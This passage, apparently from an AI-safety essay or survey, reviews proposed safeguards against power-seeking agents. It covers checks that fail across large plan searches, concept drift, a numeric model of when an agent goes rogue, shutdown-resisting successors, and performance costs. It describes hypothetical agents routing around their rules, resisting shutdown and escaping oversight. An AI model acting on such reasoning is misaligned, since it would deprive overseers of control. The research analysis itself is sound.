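Most of these designs need some part of the system to recognise harmful plans, and mistakes in this are more dangerous when the agent searches through many plans. Suppose an agent's check wrongly passes one harmful plan in 100,000. If the agent considers ten harmful plans, the check will almost certainly reject them all. If the agent considers a million, about ten will pass, and if harmful plans tend to bring better results, the agent may well choose one of them. Carlsmith discusses this as the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor", in which an agent that can't use one route to power takes the most similar route that its rules allow.

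An agent's understanding can also outgrow the ideas its rules depend on. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent whose concept of lying rests on something like Newton's physics, but which later thinks in terms of quantum mechanics. The old concept may no longer apply in the same way. Thornley's proposal has an advantage because how long an agent runs is much easier to define and measure than honesty or control. Cullen and colleagues hope for this reason that neutrality will carry over to new situations more reliably, but they haven't yet compared it with other safeguards.

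Better security can make up for some of these loopholes, and Carlsmith's comparison between going rogue and the best alternative shows roughly how much. Take an agent with a satisfaction of 60, an ambition of 200 and a failure aversion of 50. If it has a 99 percent chance of success, only an inhibition above about 139 will stop it. If better security lowers the chance to 50 percent, an inhibition above 30 is enough. At 30 percent, the agent has no reason to go rogue even with no inhibition. A flawed safeguard can therefore be enough to stop an agent with limited options, but fail to stop a more capable agent that has the same motives and better options.

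Successors remain a problem for agents that check only their own actions, so Carlsmith would tell his agent not to create others that ignore its instructions. The preference for human control that Byrnes would give his agent already counts against such a successor, though he admits that the agent might still build one by accident. A neutral agent might build a successor that resists shutdown if the successor makes more paperclips. But it wouldn't give up anything to hide the successor just to keep itself running, so people have a better chance of noticing the successor in time.

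Safeguards also reduce performance somewhat. Byrnes thinks his basic design loses little performance, and worries more about what might be needed to make it reliable, such as having people approve the agent's decisions. Thorstad asks developers to find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before giving up a lot of performance to prevent it. That is reasonable advice for today's agents, which people can usually still stop. It is harder to follow for an agent that might succeed the first time it resisted, because the evidence would come too late.
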